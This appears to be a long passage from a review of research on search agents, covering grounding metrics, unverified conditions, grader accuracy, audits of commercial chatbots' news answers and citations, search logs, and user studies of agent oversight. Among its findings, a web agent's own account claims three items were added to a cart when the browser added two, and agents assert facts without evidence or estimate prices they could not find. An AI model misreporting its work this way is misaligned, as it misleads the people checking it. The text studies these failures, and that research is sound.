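|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5 | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Untrained, with examples | 36.0 | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| DeepResearcher | 36.0 | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 38.3 | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| Search-R1 | 39.3 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |
| ASearcher | 39.8 | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |

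The trained agents were less likely to answer without good evidence. However, the untrained model given examples had the highest share of grounded reasoning steps, at only 27%, compared with 8% for Search-R1. Shao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves answers but does not teach agents to reason from evidence.

That conclusion is too strong, because under their instructions the grader marks any step without a factual claim as ungrounded. "Next, Renn's date of birth" would fail, although nothing is wrong with it. The Halden run would probably score zero, since its first three thoughts are plans and no document contains the number 47. This rule helps explain why every agent scored below 20% on planning steps, while Search-R1 scored 63% on steps that combine information. An agent's overall grounding score therefore depends partly on how often it writes a plan.

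The calibration error has a similar problem, because the grader judges whether search results are sufficient for the query, not for the user's question. In the Halden run, the dictionary entry fully answers the second query, so by this measure the ideal agent would answer at that point, before it knew when the library opened. On multi-hop questions, the measure can therefore penalise an agent for sensibly continuing to search. The figures for answering without good evidence are less affected, because they cover runs in which no search returned a clear and sufficient result.

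Agents recovered fastest when they refined a query or followed up on a result, while repeating a query hardly helped. ASearcher recovered best and also gave the best answers, but the two are linked partly by definition, because a correct answer counts as a recovery.

Shao and colleagues also describe a ReSearch answer that was marked correct but, in their view, reached through ungrounded reasoning. The question was who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. The agent found a passage saying that Jack Dee won the first series in 2001, wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, searched further and eventually answered "Jack Dee". That answer was probably wrong, because Channel 5 took over the programme only in 2011. The agent therefore had good reason to check which series was meant, though the paper treats the extra searches as unnecessary.

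### Conditions left unchecked

Some questions set several conditions that the answer has to meet together. Suppose a user asks which library Ida Renn designed that opened in the 1960s and has a copper roof. The agent finds that the Halden Library meets the first two conditions and gives it as the answer. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, call this illusory completion, where an agent treats a question as resolved although some conditions remain unverified or violated. They describe four ways it can happen, which can also occur together:

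- Bare assertion: the agent writes that the roof is copper, but nothing it read says so.
- Overlooked refutation: a page says the roof is slate, and the agent doesn't react.
- Stagnation: the agent's last few steps reveal nothing new about the roof, and it answers anyway.
- Premature exit: the agent answers without ever having addressed the roof.

To detect these failures, a grading model, gpt-oss-120b, splits the question into conditions and reads the run one step at a time. For each possible answer and each condition, it records whether the retrieved text satisfies the condition, refutes it or leaves it unknown. It also records whether the agent affirms the condition, denies it or doesn't address it. An answer is under-verified if the retrieved text fails to establish at least one condition. When people checked these verdicts, they found 93% of them accurate.

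The researchers tested agents on 215 questions with at least three independent conditions each. They also tried a tracker called LiveLedger, which shows the agent after every step which conditions the evidence has established. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Agent | Correct | Under-verified |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 13.0 | 93.5 |
| WebExplorer | 36.3 | 72.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7 | 52.1 |
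| Tongyi DeepResearch with tracker | 58.9 | 51.4 |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-20b | 36.3 | 62.8 |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-20b, with tracker | 41.4 | 57.7 |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b | 39.1 | 76.3 |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b, made to search longer | 41.3 | 52.9 |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b, with tracker | 50.7 | 49.8 |

Even Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent without a tracker, left at least one condition unverified in over half its runs. Its answer was correct but under-verified in 19.1% of runs, or about a third of the runs it answered correctly. The missing facts may have come from the model's training, but a user checking the answer would find no page to confirm them.

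The evidence doesn't quite show that the agents believed they were finished. The grader infers beliefs from the stated reasoning, and it counts an agent as having an illusion about a condition even if the agent never mentions that condition. An agent that had run out of things to try and offered its best guess would look the same. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) reports a related problem in a test of seven research agents, which often kept generating steps without making progress and didn't fully track which conditions they had met or whether they had already found the right answer.

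The paper's largest gains from tracking conditions came from ReAct with gpt-oss-120b, where under-verified answers fell by up to 26.5 points and accuracy rose by up to 11.6 points. Tongyi DeepResearch gained 2.2 points in accuracy, or about five questions, and gave only one or two fewer under-verified answers.

The 26.5-point drop may also overstate the tracker's benefit, because the same model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the agent feedback through the tracker and graded the result. The accuracy gain doesn't have this problem, since GPT-5 judged the answers. Making the agent search longer reduced under-verified answers almost as much but raised accuracy by only 2.2 points. This suggests that showing an agent which condition is still open helps more than extra searching alone. With the tracker, agents also considered more candidates and took fewer turns, though the turn count excludes the tracker's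 own work.

### When good searches and good answers come apart

Good intermediate steps can still lead to a wrong answer. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Renhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with WebDetective, a set of 200 questions that contain no hints about the route to the answer. One asks who Kane Cornes's father is. The researchers altered a copy of Wikipedia so that an agent could discover each name only by opening the previous person's page. The intended route runs from Kane to a brother, Chad, then to Chad's stepmother, Nicole, and then to her husband, Graham.

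The researchers controlled the pages, so they knew which facts an agent had found. If it had missed any, they asked the model to supply each missing fact from memory. An agent had enough knowledge if the pages and its memory together covered the route, or if the pages it opened were enough to answer the question another way.

By this measure, Song and colleagues found that GPT-5 had enough knowledge to answer 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly, so it failed on at least 28.5% despite supposedly having the knowledge it needed. For Qwen3-235B with reasoning on, the figures were 72.5% and 21.5%. Models also rarely declined to answer when they lacked the evidence. GPT-5 scored 8.9 out of 100 on a measure of appropriate refusal, and the model with the highest refusal score answered only 13.5% of questions correctly.

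Some of this gap comes from how the researchers tested memory. Asking a model to name Chad's stepmother reveals that she matters, which an agent has to discover for itself. The example route is also inconclusive because brothers can have different fathers, so a careful agent might hesitate. The measure can also be too low. By this measure, gpt-oss-120b had enough knowledge for only 16% of the questions, but it answered 24% correctly.

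The researchers also built a workflow that links each claim to a stored source and checks the claims before answering. It raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 20% to 25%, or ten more correct answers. But the workflow also explored several routes in parallel, so the checking may not account for the whole gain.

*RAVine* (Yilong Xu, Xiang Long and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on more ordinary requests. It used 84 queries from Bing's search logs that called for long answers, and a fixed collection of about 11 million web pages in which annotators had marked the relevant ones. It scored each answer by how many of the important facts it covered. This score had no significant positive correlation with search precision, the share of retrieved pages that were relevant. In one setting, Llama 3.1 8B found the largest share of the relevant pages, 8.8%, but its answers scored only 24.0 out of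 100. Qwen3-32B with reasoning on found 5.0% and scored 43.5.

Memory probably explains part of this. For some models, more than half of the facts in the answers came from runs that hadn't retrieved a single page marked as relevant. Such facts may be correct, but the model has no retrieved source to cite for them. Among runs that had found relevant pages, better searching was more clearly associated with better answers. These results may overstate the role of memory, though, because annotators probably didn't mark every useful page among 11 million.

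Faulty steps can also lead to a correct answer. In *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026) had people grade 1,500 Search-R1 runs with the help of draft labels from a model. On HotpotQA, 80% of the runs with a correct answer had no faulty step, compared with 56% on MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset, and 45% on 2WikiMultihopQA. In 22% of the 2WikiMultihopQA runs with a correct answer, the agent asserted something without any evidence.

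No run that the graders marked as error-free ended in a wrong answer. This may only reflect how errors were labelled, rather than show that checking steps catches wrong answers. The graders had a separate error category for runs that went well until the agent gave its answer, so a wrong answer could itself count as an error.

### How well models find the errors

Reading traces is slow, so most of these studies use a model to grade them. Jeon and colleagues tested how many faulty runs such graders catch. GPT-4.1-mini caught 56% to 62% of the faulty Search-R1 runs, depending on the dataset, and only 32% to 46% of the faulty ReSearch runs. When it reported an error, it was right at least 80% of the time. Its warnings are therefore worth following up, but the lack of a warning is weak evidence that a run is sound.

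Their own system, GraphRail, extracts facts from the question, the documents and the reasoning, and compares them. It caught 96% of the faulty Search-R1 runs on HotpotQA, but only 58% of the runs it flagged were faulty. Human graders found errors in about 55% of all the HotpotQA runs, so flagging every run would have caught all the faulty ones and been right almost as often.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) describes a harder test that uses longer traces and reports from research agents. The researchers planted one error in each and had two annotators confirm it. A grading model succeeded if it scored the original higher than the altered version. The best of 14 models succeeded on 46% of reasoning errors, 55% of tool-use errors and 48% of errors in the final report. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on only 19% of the reasoning errors.

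A tie counts as a failure, so the 50% expected from a coin toss is the wrong baseline for these figures. A grader that misses the error will often give both versions the same score, and Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the reasoning errors. The test is also strict, because one bad step in a long run may barely change a reasonable overall score.

The graders' task probably explains much of the difference between these results and the good agreement in SeekBench and *Beyond Correctness*. In those two studies, the grader was given one step and the relevant text, and answered a narrow question about them. Graders in *Time to REFLECT* also did better when they judged separate steps or passages than when they scored a whole run. Someone using a model to check the Halden run should therefore give it the two dates and the subtraction and ask whether the age is right, instead of asking it to judge the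 whole trace.

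## Audits and logs of deployed systems

Most of the studies so far used small open models, fixed document collections and questions from published test sets. Commercial products search the live web through private indexes, and their answers can depend on things that laboratory tests leave out, such as which news sites let a company's software read their pages. Auditors test the whole product, so they can measure how often it fails on realistic questions but can't delete a document or swap the search engine to find out why. Logs of agents' searches show what agents did across millions of sessions, but usually don't include their answers.

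### Questions about the day's news

The day's news is a good test of search because no model can have learned it in training. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models this way for 14 days in February 2026. Each day they collected articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 questions for each service. Each question was about one detail from an article, such as a figure or a place, and had five answer options. The models answered with their companies' own web search switched on. The researchers used the developer APIs, so users of the apps may get somewhat different results.

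Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. These are high scores for questions about events reported hours earlier, but they depend heavily on the type of question. The next table shows the results when the researchers changed the test. The ranges run from the worst model to the best, except in the second row, which averages all the models and gives the range across three graders.

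| Change to the test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search switched off (English questions) | 89 to 97 | 51 to 61 |
| No options to choose from (one day in April) | 87 | 70 to 71 |
| False detail added to the question (English, four models) | 88 to 96 | 19 to 70 |

In the first row, each model lost at least 31 points without search. This is good evidence that search helps commercial systems, but it doesn't test searching in steps. The second row is closer to ordinary use, where nobody supplies five possible answers.

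The scoring exaggerates the problem in the third row. In one question, the researchers credited a figure of 53% to the Heritage Foundation, but the article had credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform. The correct choice was a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". A model that detected the false credit and still chose 53% got no marks. In an open answer, it could have given the figure and corrected the name, which would help a user more than declining. Claude flagged the false detail in its written reasoning on 78% of these questions but chose correctly on only 46%, so on at least 32% its reasoning contained a warning that its chosen answer didn't. GPT-5's results are more serious because it flagged only 36% of the false details and chose correctly 19% of the time.

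Chatbots seem to handle well-known falsehoods better than newly changed details. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. One likely reason is that a search for a famous falsehood finds articles debunking it, whereas nobody has written an article correcting a detail that a researcher changed that morning.

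### Where the errors came from

Every model did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. Without GPT-4o mini, the average error rate was still about 16% in Hindi, compared with 5% to 8% in the other languages. Suzgun and colleagues attribute most of the gap to search, because the models wrote fluent Hindi but often answered from English pages. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap arose because BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which were harder in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the search tools towards English results.

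The researchers had three language models classify all 1,497 errors by cause and used the majority classification for each. In 38.8% of the errors, the search had found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7%, it had found an article on the right subject that gave different details. Together, these unhelpful search results account for 71.5% of the errors. Misreading a correct source accounts for only 3.3%.

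In the fact-checking experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, most errors occurred after the search, but the researchers had made the evidence easy to find. On the live web, more runs fail before the model has anything useful to read.

The 71.5% is still a rough figure. All three grading models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The model also writes the queries and picks the sources, so it can cause a failed search, as Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge. And some of the "errors" are disagreements between sources. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English maritime reports said 10% to 12%. A model that gave the higher figure got no marks, but a user who opened the cited page would have found support for the answer.

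How often a model cited pages was a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth of the six models for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often and ranked third. The models' choice of sources also depended on more than search quality. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. The BBC restricts automated copying of its pages, so a missing BBC link may only mean that the model's developer respects the restriction.

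### The broadcasters' audit

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists check whether AI answers left out something important or misrepresented their sources, which multiple-choice questions can't show. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, using 30 news questions that audiences had asked.

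The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. A sourcing problem could mean that the cited page didn't support the claim, that the answer had no sources, or that nobody could verify where a claim came from. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Perplexity and Copilot, so Gemini accounts for much of the 31%.

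A citation can falsely reassure readers who don't open it. In one example, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as news. The link it gave for them led to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of this information.

The broadcasters' instructions may have contributed to mistakes like this. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would add. A system told to use Radio France may use even a comedy segment as a source. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since the same report calls for more control over how AI companies use their content. That interest doesn't make the ratings wrong, but deciding whether an answer has a "significant issue" takes more judgement than marking it right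 or wrong.

The choice of questions also strongly affected the results. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The same products would have scored far better in an audit with more questions like the World Cup one. This is one reason the 45% doesn't conflict with the scores above 90% on daily news, where every question had a single short answer.

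The products also change quickly. In the BBC's part of the tests, answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), so it had probably not published a repeat by then. Other audits suggest that the problems with context have persisted. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that can lend credibility to conspiracy theories.

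### Citations in quick search and deep research

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues checked individual citations and compared products' ordinary search modes with their deep research modes. They put 303 questions to public systems and reported results as of August 2025. Of the questions, 168 were leading questions on controversial topics, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Software split each answer into statements, and a language model judged whether each listed source supported each statement.

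In the audit, citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the attached statement. The unsupported share is the percentage of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports, including sources not cited for that statement. The table gives both as percentages for the four companies with a mode of each kind.

| Company | Citation accuracy, search | Citation accuracy, deep research | Unsupported, search | Unsupported, deep research |
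|---|---|---|---|---|
| You.com | 68.3 | 72.3 | 30.8 | 74.6 |
| Perplexity | 49.0 | 58.0 | 31.6 | 97.5 |
| Microsoft (Bing, Copilot) | 65.8 | 62.1 | 23.1 | 90.2 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | 31.4 | 79.1 | 58.9 | 12.5 |

Citations were more accurate with deep research for three of the four companies, but only OpenAI's improvement was large. Even in the best case, about one in five citations didn't support its statement. An accurate citation also doesn't show where the model got the claim.

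The audit's shares of unsupported statements, which make three of the deep research modes look far worse than ordinary search, are hard to believe. Perplexity's deep research answers averaged about 30 statements and 6 citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate, or three or four per answer. A statement with an accurate citation is supported by definition. Yet the audit counted only about seven statements per answer as relevant, and if 97.5% of them had no support, the average answer contained only 0.2 supported relevant statements. Nearly all the accurate citations must therefore have been attached to statements that the judging model had labelled irrelevant, a label meant for things like introductions and closing remarks. Copilot's figures have the same problem.

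OpenAI's low figure is also doubtful. For its deep research mode, the share of relevant statements (87.5%) and the share of those that are unsupported (12.5%) add up to exactly 100%, as they do for another You.com mode. The definitions don't require this total, so these columns may have been calculated some other way.

Citation accuracy is the safer measure because it doesn't depend on the relevance judgements. It is still uncertain, because the judging model's ratings of whether a source supports a claim correlated only moderately with people's (0.62) in a check of 100 cases. The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's deep research mode, 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text.

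Deep research did not reliably produce more balanced answers to the leading questions. The share of one-sided answers fell from 83% to 63% for Perplexity and from 70% to 55% for GPT-5, but rose from 52% to 63% for You.com and from 49% to 95% for Microsoft.

These results don't isolate the effect of searching in steps. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected answers and links from the products' web pages, so they couldn't count the searches behind each answer, and an ordinary search mode may run more than one. Deep research modes also use different instructions and write much longer reports, averaging 142 statements for GPT-5, compared with 35 in its search mode. The comparison can help someone choose between two modes of the same product, but the controlled experiments described earlier are better evidence about the value of extra searches.

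### What a run contains

Researchers who want to study an agent's searches have to use systems other than the big commercial products. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) excluded commercial agents because those agents don't expose the intermediate data. They recorded runs of Search-R1 and a similar open agent, AutoRefine, on about 205,000 questions from three test sets.

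A much larger record comes from DeepResearchGym, a research search service that other people's agents can call. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to it between June and December 2025. The service has no record of which requests belong to the same task, so the researchers grouped them by timing and similarity into 3.97 million sessions.

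Nearly half of the agents' sessions consisted of a single query, and 90% of the rest had ten or fewer. Older studies of people using web search found an average of 1.7 queries per session, and 78% of sessions had only one. In 89% of cases, the agents issued their next query in less than a minute.

The number of searches depends strongly on the agent. In Pezzuti and colleagues' runs, the seven-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 averaged between one and three searches per question, depending on the test set and which of the paper's two counts is used. The three-billion-parameter version made only 284 searches for about 7,400 HotpotQA questions, so it answered nearly all of them from memory. But it also produced the collection's longest run, at 186 steps. By comparison, people usually give up after rewriting a query two or three times.

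Ning and colleagues had a language model classify how each query differed from the one before. They also reran the queries to see how much the results changed, measuring overlap as the share of documents in either set of results that appeared in both.

| Change from the previous query | Share of changes | Overlap in results |
|---|---|---|
| A different angle on the same topic | 37% | 7% |
| A repeat or near-repeat | 32% | 78% |
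| Narrower | 22% | 23% |
| Broader | 9% | 23% |

A log with ten queries may show far fewer than ten separate attempts. If an agent follows "Halden Library opening" with "Halden Library opening date", it will probably get mostly the same pages. Someone judging how thoroughly an agent searched should count the different documents returned, or at least check how much the queries differ.

In fact-finding sessions, 34% of query changes were repeats, and the share reached 43% by the ninth step. In sessions that called for analysis, 18% were repeats and 48% took a different angle. A repeated query late in a session may mean that the agent is stuck, but the agent could also be rechecking something, or the software could be resending a failed request. The logs don't include answers, so they can't show whether sessions with many repeats ended badly.

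Pezzuti and colleagues found a similar habit in their own agents, which tended to alternate between heavily rewriting a query and returning to an earlier one. When the agents added or removed just a few words, it was mostly in the early steps. A better search tool hardly changed these patterns, which suggests that the patterns come more from the agents' training than from the search results.

Ning and colleagues also measured the share of each query's new words that had appeared in earlier search results, which averaged 54%. That figure understates the connection because queries with no new words scored zero, so repeated queries lowered the average. Without repeats, the average is about 70%. This overlap doesn't prove that the agents took the words from the documents, because common words appear in long documents by chance and a model may have produced the same word without the documents.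 It is therefore compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding that more than half of agents' queries started with the model itself.

These logs record real use, which may not be typical. The 14.44 million requests came from only 558 internet addresses, an average of about 26,000 each, so many were probably from researchers training or testing agents. Ning and colleagues compared a sample with four well-known test sets and found that less than 0.4% of the queries resembled them, but the four didn't include HotpotQA or Natural Questions, which researchers often use for training. The large share of fact-seeking sessions (89%) may reflect agent training and testing more than what the public asks.

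### Asking a product how it chose its sources

Someone who can't see the log might ask the product why it chose a source. Omena, Tucci and Kishwar tried this in *Before AI agents act for us*, using ChatGPT's search feature when it ran on GPT-4o. From December 2024 to July 2025, they repeated an opening question and five follow-ups about topics such as how the model selected its sources and which search company it relied on.

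ChatGPT's explanations of its search changed over eight months. At different times, it named no search provider, only Microsoft's Bing, or several. It attributed the ranking of results to Google's PageRank method, to Bing, to the language model and to ChatGPT itself. Some of this could reflect real changes to the product, but ChatGPT did not account for the differences. It also frequently cited Reddit posts for claims about how its own search worked. An answer based on such posts shows no special knowledge of why a page came first, since any other search system could write it. Such an explanation is less useful than a bare list of queries and opened pages, which records steps the system took.

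Omena and colleagues also found that ChatGPT reused about 55% of its sources from one round to the next, which they call conservative behaviour. A good search tool might do the same when given the same prompts, since the best page on a subject often stays the best for months. The quality of the sources is a stronger ground for criticism. Commercial sites such as TechTarget and DataCamp dominated the citations, and news organisations appeared only when the researchers challenged the answers' credibility. When asked how to judge sources, ChatGPT cited a Harvard library guide that had been missing from its default answers. Users who want a particular kind of source are therefore better off asking for it at the start than asking ChatGPT to justify its choice afterwards.

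## Whether people catch more errors when they see the steps

The studies of recorded searches relied on graders whose whole job was to find mistakes. An ordinary user mainly wants an answer, and visible steps help that user only if they lead to better decisions about which answers to accept. Researchers have tested this by measuring three outcomes:

- Trust: how reliable people say the system is.
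- Checking: what people do, such as opening a source or editing a draft.
- Correct decisions: whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

These can move separately. Someone may trust a system less and still accept everything it produces. Correct decisions matter most, and they have two parts. If a share w of the answers are wrong, then

share of correct decisions = w · P(reject | wrong) + (1 − w) · P(accept | right)

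A display that makes people suspicious of everything makes them more likely to reject wrong answers but less likely to accept right ones. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and a new display makes people 20 points better at rejecting wrong answers but 5 points worse at accepting right ones. Their overall accuracy rises by 2 points from the first change and falls by 4.5 from the second, so they make more mistakes in total. The display may still be worth using if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

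### Checking a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that carries out tasks in a web browser. Most of the tasks in the studies involved finding information. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the unmodified system, which displayed a plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

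In another task, a participant believed the model's own description of its work, according to which the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The outside record correctly showed that the browser had added only two.

People found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays, with the full trace still available beside them:

- A flowchart of the agent's main actions.
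- A written explanation of the answer, with links to screenshots (the citation display).
- A specification, which listed the requirements for a correct answer and whether the agent had met them, along with any assumptions it had made.

The table gives the percentage of correct judgements about wrong and right answers.

| Display | Wrong answers | Right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
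| Flowchart | 39 | 92 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52 | 83 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65 | 100 | 8.7 minutes |

People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, the display that focused most on the process. But the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the flowchart and the specification differ by only six judgements. Each display also came with different tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier.

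For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. They saw four answers with the original trace and four with the new display. The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g:

g = J · (average with new display − average with original trace) / standard deviation

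J is a small-sample correction factor slightly below 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Original trace | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time taken, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
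| Confidence (1 to 7) when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48, and both seem to have come from accepting right answers that people sometimes rejected with the original trace. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display.

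The study is too small to show that the display doesn't help. If the judgements are treated as independent, the researchers would have needed about 90 wrong answers per display, rather than 24, for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point improvement. Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which could have hidden a difference between the displays. Nobody in the three studies saw an answer without its steps, so we can't tell from the results whether showing the steps is better than hiding them.

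### How a reasonable process can hide a mistake

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Another was reassured that the agent had visited a logical website.

A flowchart of the Halden Library run would have the same effect, because every step in the plan is sensible. Someone who approves the plan is right that it is sound, but the agent made its mistake while carrying it out. Magentic-UI made many errors of this kind. When asked to collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, for example, it usually went to the right site but didn't scroll down far enough.

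How much a reasonable-looking process should reassure someone depends on how often wrong runs look reasonable too:

odds(right | looks reasonable) = odds(right) × P(looks reasonable | right) / P(looks reasonable | wrong)

Suppose the steps look reasonable in 95% of runs that give a right answer and 80% of runs that give a wrong one. If an answer had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, seeing reasonable steps raises that to only 54%. These numbers are invented, but the real rates for right and wrong runs may well be close, because a capable model will often choose a sensible plan even when it gets a detail wrong.

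Showing more evidence can create the same problem. One person accepted a wrong answer because they could see the information they would have used themselves. In the third study, people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

The new display also put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent marked as met in its trace, even when the agent was wrong. A reader could easily mistake the tick for an independent check, when it only repeated the agent's claim. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence.

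There is still reason to show the process, because some people found errors by noticing a missing step. One saw that the agent had skipped a required check of whether the writer of a review had a child. When the specification separated the answer from the process, people went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

### Showing reasoning beside an answer

The best evidence comparing people who see the steps with people who see none comes from reasoning problems. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. A second saw its full reasoning and could then press a button to reveal the answer. A third saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer. In every group, the chatbot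 could solve only five of the ten problems by itself.

| What people saw | Problems solved | Own estimate | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Full reasoning | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |

Both kinds of reasoning raised trust, but neither helped people solve more problems. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is more reliable, because both groups used GPT-5. The summary is unlikely to have helped by more than about a quarter of a problem, given how much scores varied.

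The lower score with full reasoning is harder to interpret, because the length of the reasoning may not be what caused it. GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available, so the researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. The two models solved the same number of the chosen problems, but one may have given more persuasive arguments for its wrong answers. The button also changed how people came to the answer.

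People who saw the full reasoning overestimated their scores the most, by 2.4 problems, compared with 1.7 for the answer-only group. Fernandes and colleagues write that reasoning traces inflate people's confidence in their own performance, but the two groups' estimates were almost identical. People who saw the full reasoning overestimated more because they did worse and didn't notice. In every group, people's estimates were nearly unrelated to their actual scores.

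This may be partly because few people used the reasoning as a check. In the full-reasoning group, 35% described using the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, while 21% said they formed their own answer first and then compared. In the summary group, the figures were 28% and 29%. The researchers suggest asking users for their own thoughts before showing them the model's.

That may not be enough to stop people from deferring to the model. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers and made a decision about each candidate before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. In the first half, people and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. In the second half, people also had a rating for personality fit, which counted most towards the correct decision, and the researchers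 told them that the AI didn't have it.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, second half | Accuracy gained from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning, even though they knew the AI was missing a crucial fact. The same could happen in search. A retired librarian might remember that the Halden Library's opening was postponed, but defer to an agent that explains at length how it found the original date.

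The loss was fairly small, and everyone still benefited from the extra rating. Some of the loss may arise because the researchers measured the gain as the difference in accuracy between the two halves. Seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when people were right to rely on the AI, which left less room to improve in the second. The higher agreement in the second half is better evidence that people gave their own knowledge too little weight.

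In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether people react to mistakes in the reasoning itself. Their 68 participants read answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning put Miami in California but still ended with the correct answer, that it isn't on the West Coast. Participants accepted answers with sound reasoning 94% of the time and answers with flawed reasoning 86% of the time.

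In the Miami example the answer was right, so someone who spotted the mistake and knew where Miami is could sensibly accept the answer anyway. The effect of stated certainty is more worrying. People accepted 96% of answers when the model's response included a sentence expressing confidence and 84% when it included one expressing doubt. The researchers attached both versions to sound and flawed reasoning alike, so the sentence was no guide to whether the reasoning was sound, yet it affected acceptance more than the flaws did.

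The researchers also varied whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when the user asked for it. They found no significant difference, but with 22 or 23 people per version they could have missed a moderate one.

### Whether people check at all

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people used either AI search or a traditional search engine. The AI group finished faster and with fewer queries. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

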